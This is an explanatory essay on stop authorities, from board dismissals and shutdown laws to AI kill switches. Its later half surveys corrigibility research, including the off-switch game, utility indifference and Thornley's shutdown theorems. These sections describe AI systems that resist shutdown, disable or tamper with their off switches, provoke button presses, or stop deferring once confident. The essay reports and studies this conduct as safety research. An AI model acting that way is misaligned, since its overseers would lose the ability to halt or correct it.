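# Stop authorities that collapse on first use, and how to test them beforehand

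## What a stop authority is and what counts as collapse

A stop authority is a recognised power to halt an activity or to remove the person directing it. Examples include the red stop button that anyone riding an escalator can press and an aviation regulator's power to ground aircraft. Such powers can go unused for years, and some collapse on first use. In a collapse, the order to stop provokes a reaction that reverses the order before anyone has resolved the concern behind it, and the holder ends up less able to use the power again.

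Four kinds of stop authority matter for AI. A company's board of directors can usually dismiss the chief executive. A kill switch is any technical means of halting an AI system, from revoking its access to cutting power to a data centre. An emergency shutdown law lets a public official order a halt. The AI Kill Switch Act would give the US Department of Homeland Security this power, but the bill was still in committee at the end of November 2026, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Corrigibility is an AI system's disposition to let authorised people correct it or shut it down.

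Feldgoise, Chavez, Ji and colleagues, in *AI Kill Switches* (2026), describe possible cut-offs at every level from the hardware to the network, and point out that whoever has technical control at a given level need not be the system's developer or owner. A cut-off might disconnect a single chip or an entire data centre. Hall's *What even is an AI kill switch?* (2026) quotes Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the RAND Corporation, as saying that a local cut-off, such as unplugging a cable, is "probably technically trivial".

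Corrigibility differs from the others because it is a machine's compliance with someone else's power, rather than a power that anyone holds. The word "authorised" matters in its definition because a machine can also comply with an impostor. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) describes an AI agent that shut itself down, deleted its files and handed over its administrative privileges because a stranger had changed his display name to match the owner's.

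In an emergency, several of these powers may form a chain. An official orders a company to act, executives pass the order down, engineers cut access, and the system either shuts down or works around the shutdown. People can refuse or undo the order at most of those links.

### Perez's four questions

Perez, a law professor at Bar-Ilan University, thinks the phrase "kill switch" misleads lawmakers because it refers only to a device. He sees stopping something as a practice that also needs rules and institutions, and he breaks that practice into four questions.

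Perez asks what anyone can technically stop, including how fast the halt works, where it acts and what harm it does on the way. An escalator stops at once, usually safely, but operators must shut down a chemical plant in a set order, because the running process holds heat and pressure in check and a sudden cut can cause the release they feared. An AI agent, a system that carries out long tasks with little supervision, is harder still to stop. Perez counts at least six places to halt one, from the model to the power supply, and different firms control them. A halt at one place can leave the rest running, and no halt recalls a message that the agent has already sent.

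Stop authorities differ in who may use them. Anyone may press the stop button on an escalator. In California's oil refineries, any employee may recommend a shutdown, but the qualified operator in charge of the unit has the right to order one. These rules come from a standard that followed a 2012 fire at Chevron's Richmond plant.

Stop authorities differ in the evidence they act on. People can see the hazard on an escalator, but plant operators rely on instruments, which they can misread. At DuPont's La Porte facility in 2014, the control room received several alarms and attributed them to a familiar fault, and four workers died in a gas release. With AI, the regulated firm often judges for itself whether the evidence is strong enough, and a capable system might tamper with that evidence.

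Railways rely on the knowledge of both the passenger who smells smoke and the controller who sees the whole line. But Perez finds that almost every AI law and policy he surveyed relies on what the developer knows and leaves out the bystander.

Klaassen and Frazier (2026) arrive at much the same list in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* They criticize lawmakers for wanting kill switches without settling who would activate them, what they would do, and when using them would be justified.

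A stop can have good answers to all four questions and still be reversed within a week. Perez wants emergency orders to state resumption conditions (what must be shown before the activity may restart) and affected parties to have prompt review. He also describes six scenarios in which a stop fails, including an agent that sells off a portfolio faster than its owner can read the confirmations, a child alone with an overheating oven and no login, and a pilot who continues a bad landing. But none of the six involves someone successfully halting the system and then having to restart it because of the uproar.

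Perez includes under "who may stop it" the objections over which a holder may act. That covers the right to override an uproar, but not whether the objectors then go along with the stop, and his data suggest that this matters a lot. Perez had two language models code 1,213 incidents from a public database of AI harms, and 241 of them involved some kind of stop. Built-in technical cut-offs accounted for 32 of those. The other 209 came from companies, agencies, courts and infrastructure providers, which are run by people whom others can pressure. His categories record the kind of stop, but not whether it lasted or was soon reversed.

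### Formal and real authority

In *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, the economists Aghion and Tirole (1997) distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over decisions. A law, charter or contract confers formal authority, but real authority, they argue, goes to whoever is better informed. Shareholders formally outrank the board, yet have limited control over it. Top executives may in turn sway the board, and they often rubber-stamp whatever their own divisions propose. A boss in this position could overrule her subordinates at any time, but she holds back because she knows less than they do and might pick something worse.

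Stop authorities need a wider definition of real authority, so here the term means the ability to make a decision take effect and last. In Aghion and Tirole's account, a well-informed boss who disagrees with her subordinate overrules him, and that settles the matter. Collapse starts when overruling someone does not settle it. They note that their basic model can leave out the subordinate's option to resign, because the boss's choices there never leave him worse off on average than doing nothing. Resignation becomes relevant once her preferred choice could harm him badly, as when she dismisses a popular chief executive or shuts down the product that pays everyone's wages.

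Older writers gave more weight to obedience. *The Authority Resolution Framework* (2026) cites the sociologist Max Weber's point that the right to issue a command does not guarantee that anyone will obey it. Herbert Simon, whom Aghion and Tirole quote, held that a worker accepts a boss's authority only within a limited range of actions, the worker's "area of acceptance". An order to stop may fall outside that range even when the charter plainly permits the order.

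In a reverse case, a coalition of antivirus vendors, domain registries and service providers had no power to compel anybody when it worked to contain the Conficker computer worm, which spread from November 2008. It relied on its members' consent for anything it stopped. Perez quotes a participant who said that the group could not force its members to do anything, "because they'd quit".

### Five outcomes

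People tend to mean different things when they say a stop "failed". Five outcomes need to be distinguished, and only one of them can be a collapse.

A stop may go unused. In February 2026 a man fell at the bottom of an escalator at Davis station, near Boston, and his shirt tightened around his throat. Riders passed him for more than twenty minutes and nobody pressed the marked stop button; he died ten days later. Perez classed 340 of the 972 incidents without a stop as cases where somebody had one available but didn't use it. That figure is uncertain, because the two models agreed on whether a stop had been feasible in only about 60 per cent of incidents before Perez resolved their differences. But the reluctance is plausible. Vermeer told Hall that the incentives are "just not aligned" to use a kill switch, even where building one is trivial, because a shutdown disrupts operations and puts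 the operator at a competitive disadvantage. An unused power might also collapse if somebody tried to use it. A board that expects a revolt may never call the vote, and outsiders can't tell whether it is holding back for that reason or because it is content.

The device may fail, and the activity may resume without anyone pushing for it. In July 2013 an engineer parked an oil train overnight on a slope above Lac-Mégantic, Quebec, with too few hand brakes on. After a small fire, firefighters shut down the locomotive that was supplying the air brakes. The air pressure leaked away, and the train rolled into the town and killed forty-seven people.

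The target may evade the stop. A US court ordered Apple to let app developers link to payment pages outside its store. While the order remained in force, Apple allowed the links but charged a commission on purchases made through them and showed users a warning screen before opening them. The court held Apple in contempt, and an appeals court upheld that finding but narrowed the remedy. The Supreme Court has since agreed to hear the case.

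The stop may be reversed under pressure, as happened within days after OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023. Only this outcome can count as collapse, though it doesn't always.

The holder may also lift the stop because its conditions were met. The US Federal Aviation Administration grounded the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2019, after two crashes, and set no date for its return. It lifted the ban in November 2020, after specifying the repairs every aircraft needed before flying again. The June 2026 export-control order against the AI company Anthropic looks broadly similar, because access to its models returned after the company blocked the bypass that worried the government.

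Pressure can be present in both of the last two outcomes. Airlines want grounded aircraft back whether or not the repairs are done, and a holder may be under pressure when lifting a stop whose conditions have been met. The outcomes differ in whether the holder would have lifted the stop on the conditions alone, without that pressure.

### The three-part test

A reversed stop counts as a collapse if all three of these hold:

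1. The activity resumed with the stated concern unresolved.
2. The stop itself caused the pressure that reversed it.
3. The holder lost office, power or the willingness to act again.

The "stated concern" is the reason the holder gave when ordering the stop, not a better one someone supplied later. A concern is resolved if someone fixed the problem or showed that there had never been one. Where the stop removed a person, "resumed" means that the person came back. A vague reason makes this part of the test hard to apply, since nobody can say what would have resolved the concern. Such cases will tend to look like collapses, which seems about right, because a vague reason also makes a stop hard to defend.

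A board's decision caused the force that reversed it if that force would not have arisen had the board done nothing. This can be true even if staff had disliked the board for years.

Lost willingness is the hardest thing to observe. The best evidence is a later occasion when the trigger (the event or evidence that permits or requires a stop) was present and the holder did not act. The holder's own account also helps. If no such occasion has arisen and the holder kept both office and powers, nobody knows yet whether the authority has collapsed.

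Suppose a ferry company's charter lets its safety director suspend sailings. One winter she finds that the bow-door seals leak, and she ties up all four ships until a yard can replace the seals. Within two days the island's shops run low, crews on day rates are losing pay, and most of the captains have signed a letter threatening to join a rival line. On the third day the company's board overrules her, and the ships sail with the same seals. A month later the board amends the charter to require its consent for any future suspension. This counts as collapse because the seals still leaked when the ships sailed, the suspension caused the shortages and the captains' letter, and the director lost the power to act alone.

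This case would not count as a collapse if any one of three facts were different. If the yard had fitted new seals by the third day, the stop would have been lifted because its conditions were met, however angry the captains were. If a wildfire had broken out and the government had needed the ships to evacuate the island, the pressure to release them would have come from the fire. If the board had overruled her but left the charter alone, and she had tied up a ship the following month and kept it there until the repair was done, she would have lost one dispute but kept her authority.

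A stop authority nearly collapsed after the Deepwater Horizon oil-well blowout of 2010, when the US Department of the Interior imposed a six-month moratorium on deepwater drilling. Companies in the industry sued, and a district court suspended the measure as a "blanket moratorium, with no parameters". According to Perez, the department then replaced the moratorium with a new one that had the same effect. The judge held the department in contempt and awarded more than $500,000 in fees, but an appeals court overturned the finding because the injunction had covered only the first moratorium.

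The lawsuit was plainly a reaction to the moratorium, so the pressure came from the right source. The court also suspended the first order before anyone had resolved the concern about other deepwater rigs. But a replacement order was soon in force, and deepwater permits fell by about 71 per cent, so the activity had not returned to normal. The holder also kept its power and showed it was still willing to use it. The moratorium case therefore fails the part of the test about the holder outright, and the part about resumption at least in substance.

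The case also shows why the test doesn't consider who was right. The judge objected that the department had assumed every deepwater rig was as dangerous as the one that blew out. If so, the first moratorium was too broad and the court had good reason to suspend it. But well-founded stops can collapse too, so deciding whether the reversal was justified requires separate evidence about the danger.

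## How using a power can end it, in theory

A stop that meets resistance involves at least three decisions. The holder orders the stop, the people affected obey or resist, and if they resist, the holder persists or retreats. Game theorists analyse such sequences by backward induction. They work out what the last person to move would do, then what the person before would do knowing that, and so on back to the first decision.

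Suppose now that the ferry company's safety director has the final word. A stop that holds is worth 4 units to her. She would lose 6 by holding out against the captains and 1, in embarrassment, by retreating. The captains gain 2 if they get the stop reversed, lose 3 if they resist and she persists, and neither gain nor lose if they obey.

If the captains resist, persisting leaves her with 4 − 6 = −2 and retreating leaves her with −1, so she retreats. The captains can predict this, so they resist. She can predict that too, so she never gives the order, because doing nothing leaves her better off than giving it and retreating. If the loss from persisting falls from 6 to 4, persisting gives her 0, which is better than −1. The captains therefore obey, and she gets the full 4. The size of the loss from a fight decides the outcome even though nobody fights in either case.

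If everyone knows all the payoffs, no stop collapses, because a weak holder leaves the power unused and everyone obeys a strong one. A collapse requires somebody to be mistaken or unsure. The director might expect to lose 4 from resistance, give the order, and discover that she loses 6. The captains might also resist without being certain that she will retreat. If they think she will retreat with probability q, their expected payoff from resisting is 2q − 3(1 − q), which is positive once q exceeds 60 per cent. A known history of retreating encourages resistance by raising q.

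### Making a threat believable

Some threats are believable without any effort to make them so. In *The Art of Commitment*, a chapter on Cold War strategy, Schelling says that when Churchill promised to fight on the beaches, nobody imagined he had recalculated whether that was the right policy. Declaring war over the German attack on Poland was different, because it was a choice of policy. Schelling is interested in this second kind of threat, which commits a country to something it might prefer not to do. Halting a machine that has caught a worker's sleeve is like fighting on the beaches, but withdrawing a profitable product over a harm that has not yet happened is closer to the Polish case, and people will wonder whether the holder of the stop authority means it.

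Slantchev's lecture notes, *National Security Strategy* (2014), give three ways to make a commitment credible: reduce your own freedom of action, change your future payoffs, or manipulate the risk. The ferry director could change her payoffs by announcing that she will resign if she ever backs down. If that raises her cost of retreating from 1 to 3, she persists even when holding out costs 6, because a payoff of −2 is better than −3. Captains who believe the announcement obey, but if they don't believe it and resist, she ends up worse off than if she had kept quiet.

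Slantchev also argues that a credible threat need not hurt its target more than the person carrying it out, contrary to a common view. The director's threat is credible if she would rather persist than retreat, regardless of whether the captains would lose more than she would.

### What the holder knows

Whether she prefers to persist depends on how sure she is of her grounds. Suppose holding out lowers her payoff by 4, and the captains' engineers persuade her that there is only an even chance the seals leak. If a stop that holds is now worth 2 to her, persisting gives her a net payoff of −2, and she retreats.

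Aghion and Tirole link real authority to information, and one variant of their model closely resembles a stop authority. The subordinate may start a project without approval, and the superior may halt it later at a cost. The project matters to her either a little or a lot. The cost of halting it is higher than the small stake but lower than the large one, so she intervenes only when a lot is at stake. They compare this to impeaching a president or taking over a company. Rare use of a stop authority is therefore not in itself a sign of weakness.

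But the superior has to find out how much is at stake, and several conditions make that harder. If she has too many subordinates, she can't study each one's work. She also checks less when a decision is urgent. In the model, the sooner a project will be obsolete, the more likely she is to approve it unexamined. And when several superiors share authority and want different things, a subordinate may be able to play them off against each other.

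The right to overrule can also reduce the information available for using it well. In Aghion and Tirole's model, a subordinate whose aims differ sharply from his superior's does better by keeping quiet, because what he tells her helps her overrule him. A board that can halt a project may therefore hear less about it.

### Plans not worth carrying out

Even a well-informed and well-meaning holder can find that a stop they were right to promise is no longer worth ordering. *Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977) illustrates the problem with a flood plain where the government would prefer that nobody build. If people were sure that the government would never pay for dams and levees, they would stay away. But they know that once houses are standing, protecting them will be the government's better choice, so they build there and army engineers then build the levees.

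Kydland and Prescott say this is not short-sightedness, because the official who approves the levees may consider the entire future. By then the houses exist, and nothing makes the official count how expecting the levees affected people's choices about where to live. In their two-period version, the condition for the best plan includes the effect of tomorrow's policy on today's choices. An official deciding tomorrow leaves that effect out, because those choices have already been made. The result holds even if everyone shares the same goals and the official knows exactly what each policy will do.

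A company's promise to withdraw an AI model if it proves dangerous has the same structure. Before the launch, the promise is easy to make and gives customers a reason to keep a fallback. If customers expect the company to break the promise, they save the money and build everything on the model. When the danger appears, hospitals and banks have no substitute, and withdrawing the model would do great damage. The company then breaks its promise, partly because customers expected it to and kept no fallback.

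Kydland and Prescott recommend binding rules. A law could forbid building on the flood plain. Patents work in a similar way. Once an invention exists, letting everyone copy it would be efficient, but few people would judge patent policy by that standard, because it ignores the incentive to invent. A charter could likewise make a stop automatic when its trigger occurs. That would take the decision away from a holder who might back down, but the stop would still depend on people following the charter.

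### Rules that need defenders

The political scientist Barry Weingast studied why rulers who command the police and the army ever obey rules. Weingast (1997), in *The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of the Law*, treats the protection of rights as a coordination problem among citizens. Limits on officials last only if officials find it in their own interest to respect them. Mittal and Weingast, in *Constitutional Stability and the Deferential Court*, explain that citizens who can act together deter officials from breaking the rules because they can withdraw their support and force an offender out. But citizens disagree about rights and procedures, so they rarely act together spontaneously. They need focal points, which are rules clear enough that people recognise a breach and expect others to recognise it too. Mittal and Weingast acknowledge that scholars know too little about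 how focal points arise.

The same reasoning applies to a board's right to dismiss a chief executive. The right holds while directors, investors and managers each expect the others to treat a dismissal as final. An investor who expects everyone else to side with the ousted executive has reason to do the same, even if the charter is clear. In *Microfoundations of the Rule of Law*, Hadfield and Weingast (2014) argue more generally that the rule of law depends on how institutions, beliefs and behaviour fit together, and not on any one of them alone. They note that reformers spent some twenty years trying to establish it in poor countries and in those changing their economic system, mostly without success. Copying another company's charter may also fail, because the expectations that support it are not copied with it.

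A lawful use of power can weaken these expectations. Ingham (2025), in *Institutional Forbearance as a Mechanism of Democratic Stability*, examines actions that comply with democracy's rules but are not commonly known to do so. Some citizens protest and others go along. Each side may sincerely be defending the rules as it understands them, yet can look partisan to the other. People become less sure who would resist a real abuse, which makes the next joint response harder to organise. A stop ordered on obscure grounds could divide its natural defenders in this way. Ingham doesn't conclude that officials should always hold back, because restraint can protect one support of democracy while weakening another. The holder of a stop authority has a further reason to question restraint, since the hazard remains while she waits.

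### When joining a revolt pays

The ferry example treated the director's losses from holding out as fixed, but resisters can increase them by acting together. Ertürk (2019), in *Elite Collective Agency and the State*, argues that the credibility of a state's threats depends on how much the state would lose by carrying them out, and that elites can influence that loss if they act together. The director would have a staffing problem if one captain quit, but no ferry service if they all did.

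Each captain therefore has to guess what the others will do. Suppose a captain who joins a revolt gains b if it succeeds and loses c if it fails, while one who stays out gains and loses nothing. A captain who puts the chance of success at p does better by joining when pb − (1 − p)c > 0, or equivalently when p > c/(b + c).

With b = 1 and c = 3, the threshold is 3/4, so someone who stands to lose three times what she could gain wants to be at least 75 per cent sure of success. Failure would harm her much less if another employer offered to hire anyone who left, as Microsoft did for OpenAI's staff in November 2023. If c falls to 0.25, the threshold falls to 0.25/1.25, or 20 per cent. An employee who puts the chance of success at 40 per cent would not join before the offer but would join after it, although her opinion of the stop has not changed.

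If her colleagues have similar costs and beliefs, they cross the threshold together. Each new recruit also makes success more likely, giving the others another reason to join. Gitmez, Robinson and Shadmehr (2024) derive this result for a revolt against a ruler in *Missing Discussions*, a study of Islamic political thought. As uncertainty in their model approaches zero, almost every member of the majority revolts if the cost is below a critical level, and almost none do if it is above. A protest letter signed by nearly the whole staff is therefore weaker evidence of their views on the stop than it appears, since some may have signed mainly because they expected the others to win.

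### What global games add

The threshold doesn't explain where p comes from. Suppose everyone knows that the board will yield if half the staff leave. If the staff all expect a walkout, they will all leave and the board will yield, but if they all expect no walkout, they will all stay. Either expectation would come true, so the theory doesn't determine which outcome occurs.

*Global Games* (Morris and Shin, 2000) surveys a method that Hans Carlsson and Eric van Damme introduced for choosing between possible outcomes. In a global game, nobody knows the board's exact strength, and each person has a slightly different private estimate of it. An employee whose estimate implies that the board will fall anyway joins regardless of what the others do. An employee with a slightly higher estimate knows that some colleagues probably have estimates that low and will join, so she joins too. The same reasoning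 then applies to employees with progressively higher estimates. Employees who think the board could survive everyone leaving stay put, which gives those with slightly lower estimates a reason to stay as well, and so on down. The two lines of reasoning meet at a single cutoff, with employees joining if their estimates are below it and staying if they are above. Carlsson and van Damme's original example has two investors, each of whom does better if the other invests. Only one pattern of behaviour survives, however small the errors in the investors' estimates.

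Morris and Shin give a shortcut for finding the cutoff. The person exactly at the cutoff can treat the share of others who will join as equally likely to be anything from zero to 100 per cent. If s is the share of staff whose departure would defeat the board, the chance that at least that many join is 1 − s. She therefore joins if 1 − s exceeds c/(b + c), or equivalently if s is less than b/(b + c).

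Before the outside offer, when c = 3, the board falls only if losing less than a quarter of the staff would defeat it. After the offer, when c = 0.25, it falls if losing any share below 80 per cent would defeat it. A board that would yield if half the staff left is therefore safe before the offer but loses nearly everyone after it.

Global games also help explain why people react so strongly to public news. Morris and Shin note that financial markets seem to overreact when central bankers merely repeat what everybody knows. The reaction may be rational, because each trader learns from a public statement what the other traders have heard, and traders care about each other's reactions. An open letter with a running count of signatures would work the same way among staff, while a hundred private complaints with the same wording might not.

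### What first use reveals

Until someone challenges the holder of a power, people can only guess how strong the holder is. If they guess high, they obey, and their obedience gives nobody a reason to revise the guess. An unused power can therefore look strong for years.

Suppose outsiders think a board is equally likely to be firm or weak. A firm board holds under pressure nine times in ten, and a weak one twice in ten. Ten quiet years don't change the odds if both kinds of board would have been quiet. Then the board orders a stop and staff resist. If the stop holds, the probability that the board is firm rises to 82 per cent, and if the board retreats, it falls to 11 per cent. The chance that the next revolt succeeds, which was 45 per cent beforehand, falls to 23 per cent after a hold or rises to 72 per cent after a retreat. Employees with as much to lose as to gain need a 50 per cent chance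 of success before they join, so they would have stayed out before the stop but would join after a retreat.

Angeletos, Hellwig and Pavan (2007), in *Dynamic Global Games of Regime Change*, analyse repeated attacks on a regime, such as a central bank defending a fixed exchange rate. In their model, some people always attack in the first period, and the attack succeeds only if the regime is weak enough. If the regime survives, everyone knows that it is not that weak and knows that others know it too. From then on, there is always an equilibrium in which nobody attacks again. Surviving a more aggressive attack raises confidence in the regime further, so a board that withstands a mass walkout gains more confidence than one that withstands minor complaints.

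The gain can wear off as people gather new private information, which may make another attack possible. Angeletos and colleagues find that calm periods can alternate with periods in which a large attack could happen at any time. The gain can also wear off when the regime's underlying strength changes. A board that replaces half its directors, for example, may have to prove its strength again.

Holders who lose may get no second chance. In the model of Angeletos and colleagues, the game ends when the regime falls, and a dismissed board is in much the same position. Luo (2024), in *Reputation in Repeated Global Games of Regime Change with Exit*, models a long-lived regime that faces many short-lived opponents and finds conditions under which the regime secures the best payoff available to it. But a holder needs repeated encounters to build a reputation. Aghion and Tirole likewise argue that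 a superior who is patient and deals with enough subordinates can become known for intervening only when it matters, and that such restraint would not be credible in a single encounter. A board that dismisses one chief executive in a decade mostly can't build the kind of record that a safety inspector can build by halting work every month.

### Limits of the models

These models reduce a revolt to a few numbers that nobody observes beforehand. An engineer deciding whether to sign a letter may not know what she would lose if the revolt failed, and the board may not know how many departures it could withstand. Afterwards, an analyst can always find values of b, c and p that fit, for example by inferring from the fact that a revolt happened that its threshold was low, so the fit is no evidence for the model. A fairer test would check whether revolts become more common when something outside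 the dispute, such as a rival's job offer, reduces what people would lose by failing.

The simple versions also give everyone the same stakes and make them choose at the same time. Real staff talk, watch who signs first, and feel loyalty or anger that a payoff of 1 describes poorly. Morris and Shin call their rule about the share of others a short cut for finding the outcome, and say it doesn't adequately describe how players reason. The rule predicts a single outcome, but Angeletos and colleagues show that several can become possible again once people learn from earlier attacks. They also show that the regime's strength may determine whether it eventually falls, but not when or after how many attacks.

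The models also don't assess whether a stop was wise. The captains' calculation is the same whether or not the seals leak, unless the evidence changes what they stand to gain or lose.

Measuring real authority in an organisation is hard too. Aghion and Tirole suggest counting how often superiors overrule subordinates, but they warn that a subordinate who expects a refusal may never make the proposal. Counting stops has the same flaw, since a holder of the power who expects a revolt may never order one. Aghion and Tirole also suggest finding out whose favour people seek, on the theory that those people hold the real authority.

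## When a machine has reason to accept being switched off

The ferry captains resist a stop because it costs them pay. A machine earns nothing, but it may still have a reason to keep running, because it can't finish most tasks if it is switched off. The computer scientist Stuart Russell gives the example of a robot told to fetch coffee: "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". Even without an instinct for self-preservation, a robot that picks whichever actions best achieve its goal, and understands that someone might switch it off, will tend to favour actions that make this less likely.

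*Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) proposes that a corrigible system should tolerate, and preferably assist, its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off. It should not manipulate or deceive them. If a safety measure such as a shutdown button breaks, the system should repair the fault or at least report it. Any further systems it builds should also be corrigible.

They reject the obvious method of penalising deception and tampering. A system that stands to gain from deceiving people would then have reason to look for methods the penalties don't cover. They compare adding penalties to fixing a toaster that burns bread by adding a refrigerating element. They want a system that never has an incentive to deceive or tamper.

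Researchers disagree about how many goals give a machine an incentive to avoid being switched off. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) explains an argument by Alexander Turner and colleagues, in which an agent can enter one of two rooms or a state where it stays off for good. Only the rooms offer further options, so the agent will tend to avoid the off state under most ways of valuing the alternatives. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, replies that a system may have several goals at once, including respect for what people want, so staying on might serve one goal and defeat another.

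Thorstad also disputes a theorem by Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar, which treats every set of values consistent with a system's training as equally likely. If they were, a system's training would be no guide to how it will behave in new situations. But Thorstad says that a model that has learned not to steal a garden snake is also unlikely to steal an albino one. If that is right, resistance to shutdown depends heavily on the values a system learns in training, and designers need a way to instil the right ones.

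### Paying a system not to care

Suppose a system expects 10 units of value from continuing its task, and its designers assign 3 units to shutting down properly. The system then has reason to stop anyone from pressing the shutdown button. If they assign 15 units instead, it has reason to provoke someone into pressing it, perhaps by doing something alarming.

In *Utility indifference*, Armstrong (2010) looked for a way between the two. He imagined a guard with a finger on a detonator, ready to destroy an AI if it turned against people. A very intelligent AI could take control of the detonator or the guard, so Armstrong asked what would happen if the AI were indifferent to being destroyed.

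Soares and colleagues analyse a version that compensates the system for shutting down. Let U_N be the value of its normal task and U_S the value of its behaviour after a press. For each action a that the system might take beforehand, the compensation is

f(a) = E[U_N | no press, a] − E[U_S | press, a].

In the example, the compensation is 10 − 3 = 7, so the system expects 10 whether or not someone presses the button and gains nothing by preventing or causing a press. It still shuts down when someone presses the button, because the compensation doesn't depend on what the system does afterwards.

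The compensation also cancels penalties that the designers wanted to keep. Suppose the system is writing software for cranes on a building site. Making the cranes obey the shutdown button takes a little effort and lowers the value of the task from 10 to 9.9. Without this feature, the cranes keep moving after a press, which the designers score at −1,000. But the compensation then rises to 1,010, so the system expects 10 whether or not the button is pressed. It therefore leaves the feature out to gain 0.1.

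A stranger fault arises because the system acts as though nobody will ever press the button, so it can make its prospects look better by arranging a press whenever things go badly. Soares and colleagues illustrate this with a coin worth 10 to the system if it lands heads and nothing if it lands tails. The system builds a small arm that presses the button on tails because it values doing so at 10, compared with 5 for just watching the toss. It arrives at 10 by counting only the cases where nobody presses, and in those the coin has always landed heads.

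They think a different kind of reasoning might fix this second fault. The system would work out what would have happened without a press, in which case tails would still come up half the time. They see no comparable fix for the cranes, because offsetting losses after a press is central to the method.

### The off-switch game

Indifference gives a system no reason to keep its off switch working. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) try to provide such a reason. Their robot works for a person but isn't sure what she values. It is considering an action worth U to her, and switching off is worth 0. It can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and let her decide whether to switch it off.

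Acting at once yields E[U], the average of U over everything the robot thinks possible. If the robot defers, a rational person allows the action when U is positive and switches the robot off when U is negative. Deferring therefore yields E[max(U, 0)]. This is never lower than E[U] or 0, because max(U, 0) is never lower than U or 0.

Suppose the action's value U is +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Acting has an expected value of 6 − 4 = 2. Deferring has an expected value of 6, because the person blocks the action when it would do harm. The difference of 4 is the expected harm she prevents.

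The advantage of deferring depends on her knowing something the robot doesn't. If she pressed the switch at random, deferring would only give up some of the 2 units the robot could get by acting.

Suppose she makes the wrong choice with probability e, whether the action is good or bad. Deferring then yields 6(1 − e) − 4e = 6 − 10e, which exceeds the 2 from acting only while e is below 0.4. More generally, if the robot believes the action is good with probability p, where p is at least one half, acting yields 20p − 10 and deferring yields 10p − 10e. Deferring is better when e is less than 1 − p, which means the person is less likely to be wrong than the robot is. If the robot is 99 per cent confident that the action is good, deferring is better only when e is below 0.01.

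Sometimes the robot should ignore the off switch. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that is taking a toddler to preschool alone and shouldn't offer the child a big red off switch. Their main model of human error assumes that people mostly make mistakes when little is at stake. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues, 2017) extends their analysis to any beliefs and any pattern of error, and finds that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics.

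### When the machine grows sure

The person's decision is the robot's only source of new information in this game, but a real system could also read, watch people and ask questions. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that such a robot might disable its switch, learn what it needs to know, and then decide for itself. As p rises towards 1, the rate of human error the robot should tolerate falls towards zero. Once it has learned everything it can, it has little reason to defer to anyone who makes mistakes. Critics call this the problem of fully updated deference.

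If the robot's confidence is justified, the person may be better off when it ignores her mistakes. The danger is a system that is confident and wrong. Soares and colleagues imagine designers who tell a system to maximise people's inner satisfaction, expecting to correct it by voicing their dissatisfaction. The system may have reason to learn whether opiates or stimulants work better, but it would still resist attempts to stop it drugging people, because its uncertainty doesn't cover whether inner satisfaction is the right goal.

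Hadfield-Menell and colleagues find that a system becomes less useful if its designers respond by keeping it permanently unsure. The system produces the most value when its uncertainty matches the evidence, and the loss from adding more uncertainty grows with the number of options it has.

Thorstad answers that an order to stop is itself evidence of danger. How much this helps depends on the stakes. Suppose the robot is 99 per cent sure that an action is good, the person errs 2 per cent of the time, and she orders a stop. By Bayes's rule, the chance that the action is good falls to 0.0198/(0.0198 + 0.0098), or 67 per cent. A robot weighing +10 against −10 would still carry on, but it would stop if the bad outcome were −500. With those higher stakes, deferring in advance would also have been the better choice for any error rate up to about a third. A machine that grows more confident therefore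 keeps the strongest reason to defer when a mistake would be disastrous, provided that it counts the disaster as people would, which the satisfaction-maximiser in the drug example does not.

### Learning through interruptions

Interruptions can also distort what a machine learns by trial and error. If workers halt a delivery robot whenever it crosses a busy yard, it may learn that crossing the yard brings no reward, or that it gets more reward where nobody can reach it to stop it.

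In *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016), Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong treat an interruption as something that forces the agent to change its behaviour. As Hadfield-Menell and colleagues summarise the result, some learning methods still find the behaviour that would have been best without interruptions, as long as there are limits on how often people interrupt. These "off-policy" methods can learn the value of one way of behaving while the agent follows another.

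A system whose learning isn't distorted by shutdowns can still work out that disabling its switch would help it finish a task. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues see their off-switch game as complementary to Orseau and Armstrong's work. The game is about when the best behaviour allows a shutdown, while Orseau and Armstrong study when shutdowns leave learning undisturbed.

### Thornley's theorems

In *The Shutdown Problem*, Thornley wants an agent that shuts down when someone presses a button, doesn't try to prevent or cause the press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. He proves three theorems that suggest useful agents will often fail at least one of these requirements.

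In the First Theorem, the agent can leave the button alone, try to prevent a press or try to cause one. It tries to prevent a press if it prefers the outcome in which the button stays unpressed, and tries to cause one if it prefers the outcome in which the button is pressed. Most of the theorem's six conditions are mild, such as the requirement that the agent think one step ahead. A more debatable one is that the agent cares only about results, not about whether it has tampered with the button.

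The Second Theorem suggests that a useful agent will rarely lack a preference about when it shuts down. Thornley imagines an agent that always prefers to discover more facts. Its life can be short or long, and it can discover zero to five facts in either, which gives 36 ways to pair a short life with a long one. Suppose it is indifferent between a short life with three facts and a long life with two. Then it must prefer a long life with three facts to that short life. Each short life can therefore tie with at most one long life, so at most 6 of the 36 pairs are ties, and the agent has a preference in the other 30 or more.

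According to the Third Theorem, an agent patient enough to give up something now for a larger gain later will, in some cases, also give up something now to influence whether anyone presses the button later. The more patient the agent is, the more it will give up. Patience also makes an agent useful, so designers face a trade-off.

Thorstad objects that these preferences leave out the effect of being asked. His dog would rather eat something revolting than leave it, but drops it when told to. A system could likewise prefer to stay on but prefer to comply once someone asks it to stop. It might take the request as a warning or care about respecting people's wishes. In the second case, it would violate the First Theorem's debatable condition.

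Thornley considers training agents to dislike tampering, but doubts that anyone could be confident that the dislike was general and strong enough. Thorstad thinks that failing to obey perfectly is very different from causing a catastrophe after an emphatic warning. He is right that the theorems don't make resistance inevitable. But someone relying on a stop authority needs to know that a particular system will comply, so Thornley's doubt about verification still matters.

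### Agents with gaps in their preferences

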